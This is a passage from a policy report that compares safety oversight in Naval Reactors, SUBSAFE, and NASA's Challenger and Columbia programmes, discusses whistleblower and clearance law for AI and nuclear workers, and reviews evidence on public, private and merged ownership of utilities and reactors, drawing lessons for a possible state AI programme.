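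A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, went through the FBI's files with the board before the hearing, but Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see them. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what it learned about his discussions with his lawyers. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, told the board that it appeared to be trying a man for his opinions.

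The board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, although all three members thought he was loyal. One of the majority's four reasons was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they found "disturbing". On 29 June the AEC's commissioners agreed, four to one, that his clearance should not be restored. Their majority opinion dropped the hydrogen bomb as a reason and relied on defects in his character and on his associations. His contract, and his clearance with it, would have expired the next day.

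In 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes a flawed process that broke the AEC's own regulations. Whitcomb (2022) reported that Granholm's order also suggested that Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb had led to the revocation.

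### Opinion or candour

The AEC's defenders have a better case than the 2022 order might suggest. In the winter of 1942–43 Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but waited months to tell security officers. He then gave them a false account, saying an intermediary had approached three people, and withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it. At the hearing he admitted inventing the story. Robb also caught him in a smaller error. Oppenheimer had told Congress's Joint Committee that Seaborg, who missed the October 1949 meeting, had not expressed a view on the hydrogen bomb, but Seaborg had sent him a letter reluctantly favouring work on it.

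Groves, who had insisted on hiring Oppenheimer in 1942, testified that he would not clear him under the stricter rules of 1954. Other committee members who had given the same advice on the hydrogen bomb kept their clearances, and one of them, Rabi, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman. The AEC could have acted against these members too if it had wanted to punish the opinion itself.

The AEC already knew about the Chevalier episode when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and Strauss was a commissioner then too. The main changes since then were Oppenheimer's 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb and the enemies it had made him. His dishonesty in 1943 was real and gave the commissioners a reason they could defend, but the quarrel over the bomb best explains why anyone reopened the file. Most people with long careers have something in their files that could be reopened. An adviser who watched the hearing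 would have learned that an unwelcome recommendation could bring back old mistakes years later, even if the final ruling did not mention the recommendation.

### Objecting with a security clearance

Several laws now restrict what people who object to classified work can disclose. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give defence information to people not entitled to it, punishable by up to ten years in prison per offence, and the courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. The Atomic Energy Act goes further for nuclear weapons by making design information secret from the moment anyone produces it. No equivalent law covers AI. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Most AI research at private companies therefore falls outside the classification system today, but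 a single state programme would bring it in.

Prosecutions are rare, and a dissenter is more likely to lose a clearance. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then fired him. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch should judge whether a person can be trusted with one.

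Egan was not a whistleblower, but lower courts have applied the ruling to people who say they lost their clearances for whistleblowing. Congress and President Obama later barred agencies from using clearances to retaliate against whistleblowers. An employee can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, and Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

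People with clearances have legal ways to report wrongdoing. Most civil servants can take classified concerns to an inspector general. Under a 1998 law, if an intelligence employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general who finds it credible, it should reach the congressional intelligence committees within about three weeks. In 2019 the acting intelligence director withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, but the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told Congress that it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following year and about 17 other inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled the 2025 dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

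The 1998 law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Szilard and the advisers of 1949 thought a lawful decision was a terrible mistake, and the modern channels would not protect that kind of objection much better than the old ones did. A researcher in a state AI programme could report that a manager had falsified a safety test, but would have far less protection for arguing that the programme should not build the next model.

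### Objecting inside an AI company

An employee of an AI company can make that argument in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. His warning added to the pressure on lawmakers to act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Staff can also organise, as some at Google DeepMind have done against military work.

The number of employees signing collective letters about AI has grown quickly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously, The Hill reported. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington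 for a way to slow AI*.

Amodei signed this second letter, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even so, 267 signatories chose to remain anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may simply have wanted privacy, but almost a quarter of the signatories were unwilling to put their names to a position that their own chief executives supported.

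Money and contracts can keep employees quiet without any secrecy law. In 2024 OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given him little help.

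They also describe the dismissal of a senior OpenAI safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, a common problem when an employer can cite a reason other than dissent, as the AEC did in 1954.

Aschenbrenner, who wants a guarded national project, has been through a similar dispute. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says a major reason was a memo he sent to the board about the company's weak security, which OpenAI denies. Two months later, he told his side of the story in a podcast interview. The secrecy rules of the project he proposes would probably prevent a fired employee from doing the same.

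Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some company employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Such a channel helps only if managers act on the reports. Engineers opposed the launch of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 but could not make managers act on their objections.

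The law's protections are also narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not qualify. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Unless it reports a breach of the act itself, a warning must concern a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not protect employees who go to the press. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That bill might remove these protections.

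### The federal whistleblower bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This standard is much easier to meet than California's, and the danger need not be illegal. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades.

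Under the bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker could take a concern to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. Remedies for retaliation would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not force these disputes into private arbitration. Unlike the programme for reporting securities fraud, the bill offers no reward, so an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares would still have a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

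The bill has made little progress despite support from both parties. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

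Another bill, introduced in September by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would tighten control over employees. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, and to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any acute national-security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It mainly targets spies and thieves, who are a real danger, but a company might also treat an employee who gave safety documents to a journalist as an insider threat.

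Grassley's bill would do less for researchers in a single state programme. It regulates how employers treat their workers, but the government decides who keeps a clearance. A contractor could truthfully tell a researcher who had lost her clearance that it did not want to dismiss her but had no work for anyone without one. If the researchers became civil servants, they would instead come under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which does not cover the intelligence agencies and lets the president exempt other agencies whose main work is intelligence.

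## The Navy's reactors and NASA's Space Shuttle

Whistleblower laws protect people after they have objected, but whether anyone acts on the objection depends on who inside the programme can stop the work. The board that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, considered this question. It compared the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) with the part of the US Navy responsible for nuclear submarines. Both were state programmes that relied on large contractors and used dangerous technology. The Navy had run reactors at sea for nearly fifty years without a reactor accident, while NASA had lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts in 22 years of Shuttle flights.

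### One office for every naval reactor

Admiral Hyman Rickover set up the Navy's reactor office in 1948, according to a later director's testimony to Congress, kept by NR-HA, a website for the office's former staff. The office, now called Naval Reactors, belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It handles everything from research and design to training, maintenance and disposal, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Ships' crews do the daily work of running the reactors, within limits that Naval Reactors sets. Its engineers cannot hand their design errors to someone else.

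Rickover ran the office for more than thirty years, and the arrangement could have ended with him. Days after he left, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), which put one technically qualified person in charge of both departments' units for eight years. The secretaries of energy and the Navy can end or extend that term by agreement, but neither can remove a director alone. Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984 and moved the provision within the U.S. Code in December 2025. Under the Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the order stays in force until Congress changes the law, so a new president cannot quietly drop it the way Truman could drop Roosevelt's promises to Churchill.

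The manager of a large programme normally has to balance cost, schedule and safety. Naval Reactors gives authority over technical requirements to engineers who are not responsible for cost or schedule, and a manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs a waiver from them. These engineers are also responsible for safety. The Board preferred this arrangement to leaving safety to a separate office that only monitors it.

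The office's leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management itself has to examine the proposal critically. Contractors put their recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed letters and are supposed to ignore what headquarters would like to hear. The office also records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to drop one can find out why it exists. Between 1996 and 2003 it taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's *Challenger* accident.

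By 2003 the nuclear navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. (One reactor in service for a year makes one reactor-year.) If accidents happened at a constant rate r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

e^(−5,500r).

This chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 1 in 1,800. The Navy's record is therefore good evidence that its accidents are rarer than that, but it cannot show how much rarer.

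### Certifying submarines after the *Thresher*

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and sprayed seawater onto electrical equipment. The reactor then shut down, and the submarine lost the power it needed to climb. The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident, even though the shutdown probably helped sink the submarine.

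Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface after a flood. Until a submarine was certified, its captain had to stay within limits on depth and manoeuvres. Certification requires written evidence that the critical parts meet their specifications.

Programme managers may adjust a SUBSAFE requirement only with the approval of the engineers who own it and of a separate organisation that checks compliance. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan told Congress that his directorate at the Naval Sea Systems Command held the authority over those requirements. The Board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers and was relatively immune to budget pressure.

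The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and it has lost one at sea since. USS *Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 men, and nobody has established why. The Navy had postponed the submarine's full SUBSAFE work and restricted its depth, so it was not certified. No certified submarine has sunk. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine back to Guam.

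The programme depends on honest record-keeping, however. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. No submarine is known to have failed as a result, but the Navy's checks missed the fraud for three decades.

### The night before *Challenger*

NASA's first Shuttle accident began with a joint in the solid-fuel boosters, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal against hot gas. A presidential commission found in *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of its 1986 report, that managers at NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. In a July 1985 memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers that without a full-time team on the joint they stood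 "in jeopardy of losing a flight".

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA would not accept the recommendation and told Thiokol to reassess its data. The company's staff in Utah left the call to talk privately, and a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation against the engineers' advice. Boisjoly later called this private discussion unethical in *Ethical Decisions*.

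At earlier reviews NASA had expected contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but that night it effectively asked them to prove that launching was unsafe. The engineers had shown that cold might stiffen the seals, but they could not prove that a cold launch would fail.

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch the next morning, and all seven people on board died. The officials who made the final decision had not heard about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident judged it highly unlikely, in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. NASA had a safety staff, but according to the commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference.

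Managers and engineers also disagreed about the Shuttle's overall risk. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that on the managers' figure NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

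*Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. Based on the engineers' estimate of the risk, the chance of at least one loss by then was about 22%; based on the managers' estimate, it was about 1 in 4,000. NASA eventually lost two vehicles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which was slightly worse than the engineers had estimated.

Both of the best-known objectors suffered professionally for testifying. Thiokol demoted McDonald but reinstated him after members of Congress threatened its contracts, and he led the redesign of the joint. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who left the company. Politicians could protect McDonald because they could read his testimony in the newspapers. Such protection would be harder to arrange in a classified programme.

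The commission blamed the accident largely on poor communication, and *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes that most later writers added support for that view. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account, which instead emphasised a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually came to see abnormal results as normal. Each Shuttle that returned safely with a damaged O-ring made the damage look less alarming. A hotline would help managers who had not heard about a problem but do little for those who had heard about it many times and stopped worrying.

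### One contractor for the Shuttle

The commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own staff and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it and report directly to the head of the agency. But he did not get direct authority, and the field centres' safety staff still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congressional auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

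The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. In 1994 NASA was managing 86 separate Shuttle contracts with 56 firms, and it began to consider merging them. In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, recommended giving operations to a single company. The Kraft report called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed considerably less government oversight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it also recommended that NASA shrink its safety and quality organisations without reducing safety.

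The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton. NASA had always used two engineering teams there, one from the government and one from the contractor, to catch each other's mistakes, and Garcia thought removing this check was the biggest threat to crews since *Challenger*. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme from Washington, resigned over a related change that returned control of the programme to a field centre, where it had been before 1986.

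None of them stopped the merger. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two main operations contractors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance. NASA chose it without a competition and signed the Space Flight Operations Contract with it on 1 October 1996. Rockwell's half passed to Boeing that December.

To protect safety, the contract required United Space Alliance to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee. The company could also keep 35% of any money it saved, while NASA took the rest. NASA still decided whether to launch, but its staff moved from "oversight", which meant inspecting the work, towards "insight", which meant reviewing the contractor's data.

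| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| Of these, at NASA headquarters | 120 | 32 | 12 |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |

The government's Shuttle workforce fell by 55% and the contractors' by 40%. These figures cover all Shuttle workers, so the cuts to safety checks are clearer in the inspection figures reported by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Kennedy cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. Marshall cut its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Kennedy's managers discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting a contractor's work, and between October 2000 and March 2003 inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections.

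More than half of the fall in government staff came before the contract took effect, so the merger cannot be the only cause. Politicians wanted a cheaper Shuttle, and NASA was already cutting staff to pay for the space station. The merger gave managers a reason to think they could keep cutting. It also made the cuts hard to reverse, because experienced engineers had changed jobs and NASA had come to depend on the contractor's expertise. By 2000 NASA had decided the cuts had gone too far and started hiring again.

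The contract probably saved more than $1 billion in its first six years, though its supporters had promised up to $1 billion a year. Marshall and its contractors had refused to join, so NASA never completed the merger. The programme therefore had a more complicated structure than before and fewer government engineers who understood it.

### How NASA lost *Columbia*

Eighty-two seconds after *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers declined to get them because the engineers had not shown that the crew was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures. As in 1986, the people who were worried had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

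The Board found that a reorganisation at Boeing had left less experienced engineers to assess the damage to *Columbia*, and merging AI laboratories could create a similar risk. Boeing estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which a team in California had always run. Boeing had just moved the work to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to move. In October 2002, NASA had predicted that the move would increase the risk to flights until the end of 2003. The *Columbia* analysis was the first that the Houston staff did without guidance from California. Nobody consulted the California team, even though the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could model.

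The safety staff were present this time, but they said very little. The head of the Shuttle safety division at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and he was expected to review his own work before each launch. Of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew, 3,233 were flying with waivers, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

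The Board did not claim that the merger had caused the accident, and it called the defects in inspections and quality checks unrelated to the accident. Its main finding was that the Shuttle programme controlled the schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers, so nobody with equal standing could refuse it. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would grant all waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick wrote on Flight International's website that the Board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone could keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years.

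NASA adopted a version of this. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, who had returned to NASA in 2002, both voted against launching *Discovery* because engineers had not finished dealing with the foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take refuge in the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle. The new authority could not stop the launch, but Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why, unlike the person who made the decision in 1986. *Discovery* landed safely.

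The Shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without another loss before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights without a loss.

### How fair the comparison is

The Board knew the Navy well and may have judged it generously. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, was a retired admiral. Its executive secretary had spent 33 years at Naval Reactors, and several of its analysts had also come from there, according to NR-HA's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. But NASA had begun studying the Navy's SUBSAFE programme before *Columbia*'s final flight, as NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) shows, and the *Challenger* commission had criticised weak safety staff 17 years before the Board's report, without drawing on the Navy's submarine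 experience.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Navy's job was easier to learn. It ran many reactors of broadly similar design for thousands of reactor-years and changed them slowly. By 2003 the shuttles had spent a combined total of about three years in orbit, and each flight put enormous stress on a vehicle that was still partly experimental. The Navy would probably have lost some shuttles too. The Navy also had steadier funding, so the comparison cannot show how either organisation's structure would have performed with the other's budget.

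The Navy's incentives were unusual as well. Its crews lived close to the reactors, and Rickover went on the first sea trials of most nuclear submarines. A serious accident could also close American and foreign harbours to the whole nuclear fleet. But sharing the danger does not by itself keep a programme safe. Astronauts flew on the Shuttle and had friends throughout NASA, yet nobody asked the *Challenger* crew about the O-rings.

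The Soviet navy also ran submarine reactors under state ownership and strict secrecy, and it had several fatal reactor accidents. Eight men died within weeks after the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant in 1961, and ten died in 1985 when a reactor exploded during the refuelling of K-431. Centralised state programmes using much the same technology can therefore have very good or very bad safety records.

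Critics of the American programme say that secrecy hides its problems, and outsiders have little means of checking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors, and Congress exempted Naval Reactors from oversight by the safety board for the weapons plants. The claim that there have been no reactor accidents also depends on how the Navy defines an accident. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking very small amounts of radioactive water for about two years, during visits to several ports. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme for cheating on qualification tests, which some of them had been doing for years.

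These cases show that the Navy's culture is less perfect than the Board's account suggests, but they do not show a hidden disaster. A core meltdown in port would be very hard to conceal, but near misses would be much easier to hide, and researchers need records of near misses to judge how close the Navy has come to an accident. The good record is probably real, but the public has to take the Navy's explanation of it largely on trust.

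### What a young technology could copy

Any programme could immediately stop the people responsible for its schedule from granting waivers. An AI developer, for example, could bar the manager responsible for a release date from excusing a model from a safety test. But the Navy's engineers defend detailed requirements based on long experience, whereas AI developers have few agreed standards to waive. So at first, an AI programme's technical authority would mostly have to do another job on the Board's list, deciding which strange results count as anomalies. It would need good engineers and computers of its own, because NASA's safety staff could not challenge analyses they could not repeat.

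The Navy's burden of proof is harder to copy. The Navy can demand evidence that a submarine is safe because its engineers know what such evidence looks like. OpenAI released Astra after outside testers told the company they could not say whether it was safe. A programme that applied the Navy's rule would have waited, possibly for a long time, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence. Its leaders would face great pressure to ask for proof of danger instead of proof of safety, as NASA's managers did twice.

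A long term for the director is easy to legislate and protects a cautious director from an impatient minister, but it protects a reckless one just as well. Rickover chose his own staff and shaped the office's culture for decades, and a law can preserve such a culture but not create one. A new programme also cannot gain thousands of reactor-years of experience by copying an organisation chart. It can copy the Navy's habit of recording the reason for every rule and teaching staff about other people's accidents, and doing so is inexpensive.

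Managers can easily invite minority opinions, then record and ignore them. The Board noted that NASA already had an anonymous reporting system, yet dissent rarely reached the top. Managers would find it harder to evade a rule that the final decision-maker must hear each objection directly from the person who holds it, as Griffin did in 2006.

The Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks the Air Force's launches. It has its own laboratories and no stake in the schedule. It follows a rocket from the design stage and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has verified that the vehicle is ready. Launches it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, though these figures came from an Aerospace Corporation presentation and may reflect different rockets as much as better checking. Still, this model suits a young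 technology better than the Navy's does, because the checkers need access from the beginning and government funding that does not depend on their approving the launch, rather than a century of experience or control of the whole programme.

Consolidation would make some of this harder. Some of the people who best understand the existing safety tests would probably refuse to move to Aschenbrenner's secure site, as many of Boeing's experienced engineers refused to move to Houston. A programme could keep the old teams working until the new ones had handled several models under the old teams' supervision. NASA and United Space Alliance had planned a gradual handover of this kind for the *Crater* work, but had not finished it when *Columbia* took off.

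## Safety records of power plants and water utilities under public, private and merged ownership

The Navy and NASA were both state programmes, but their safety records differ so much that generalising about state ownership from either one could be misleading. Studies of hundreds or thousands of ordinary facilities are a useful check. Power plants and water utilities suit these studies well because governments own some and companies own others, the same laws apply to both, and regulators record the violations they find.

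### Public and private facilities under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) uses US Environmental Protection Agency records to compare how well public and private facilities obeyed two laws. For the Clean Air Act, it covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Power plants and hospitals are the large air polluters that governments most often own. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals in the study. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of them.

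Public and private facilities can differ in ways unrelated to ownership, so Konisky and Teodoro used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They held constant past violations, the size of the polluter or utility, local poverty, income and unemployment, and, for water, whether it came from the ground or from rivers and lakes. The table gives their estimates for a public facility compared with a similar private one. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

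| Outcome | Public compared with private | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation in a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
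| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gaps are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. In an average year about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some clean-air rule, and public ownership raised that by about one percentage point. At water utilities, public ownership added 0.02 health violations per utility a year, or one every 50 years.

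The widest gap was in monitoring violations, which happen when a utility fails to take water samples, test them properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations show the effect of ownership better than health violations do, because a polluted river can cause a health violation at a well-run utility, whereas managers are responsible for whether their staff take samples. A utility that does not test its water may not find out that it is unsafe, so the true gap in health violations could be wider than the recorded one.

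The evidence on penalties is weaker. In an Indiana University press release, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky says that the government is "less likely to come down hard" on public violators. The evidence supports this well only for fines. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap in enforcement between public and private water utilities also counts as evidence, because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country. This is only partly convincing, since chance still affects which violations a regulator pursues in a given year.

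Two other results suggest caution. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large air polluter, not only power plants and hospitals, public facilities still had more violations but the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. An earlier study of drinking water, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec in 2008, concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its figures do show several differences by ownership and, after allowing for the different methods, broadly agree with their own.

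Most of the public facilities were also small and local. The federal government owned only 15 of the 346 public power plants and 73 of the water utilities. The study is therefore good evidence about towns and counties, but much weaker evidence about a national agency with a secret programme.

### Why regulators may go easier on governments

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by comparing how hard it is for each kind of owner to obey the law and how much each risks by breaking it. New equipment costs a city and a company about the same, but the company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while the city's managers have to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water bills. The city also has less to lose by breaking the law. A company may lose customers and investors, and in an extreme case its licence, but a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply. If it fines the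 city, the residents it is trying to protect end up paying.

A public agency can also appeal to its political allies. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal made this point in 1977 and suggested that people who want more regulation might have to favour leaving daily management in private hands. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, soon provided an example when it lost in court over the harm its Tellico Dam would do to an endangered species, then got an exemption from Congress.

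The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Konisky and Teodoro did not measure political costs, and they ask for case studies of how regulators decide. Public hospitals and utilities may also have harder jobs, because governments often serve people no company wants as customers. The controls for local poverty and income only partly account for this, because a utility in a prosperous county can still be short of money.

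If the explanation is right, it would apply more strongly to a single AI programme than to a water utility, because the programme would have the president among its allies and no domestic competitor to take over its work if a regulator stopped it. The Department of Energy's treatment of the safety board for its weapons plants fits the same pattern.

### The sale and merger of American reactors

The best statistical evidence on mergers comes from nuclear power. Until the late 1990s most American reactors belonged to utilities with local monopolies, and state officials set prices to cover the utilities' costs plus a return. When a reactor stood idle, customers paid for much of the loss. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers that sold power at market prices. The buyers soon grew,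 and by 2012 three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012).

Most of the companies that sold reactors were already private, so the sales are better evidence about competition and merger than about privatisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected all the reactors before and after the sales.

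The new owners had a strong reason to keep their reactors running. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from each extra hour of operation at a typical plant at about $120,000. Davis and Wolfram, using reactor records since 1970, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and found that the plant sales had a similar effect.

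An owner could shorten a shutdown by managing the repairs better or by skipping some of them, and the two cannot be distinguished from output figures alone. Reassuringly, the new owners did not simply cut spending. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites Davis and Wolfram's estimate that higher operating costs and new equipment used up about 14% of the extra revenue.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined safety directly. Accidents and malfunctions were becoming rarer at American reactors generally, so a simple comparison of the sold reactors before and after would have given the new owners credit for a national trend. Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the reactors that nobody sold:

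effect = (sold after − sold before) − (unsold after − unsold before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be the 0.5 drop minus the 0.3 drop, or 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the sales.

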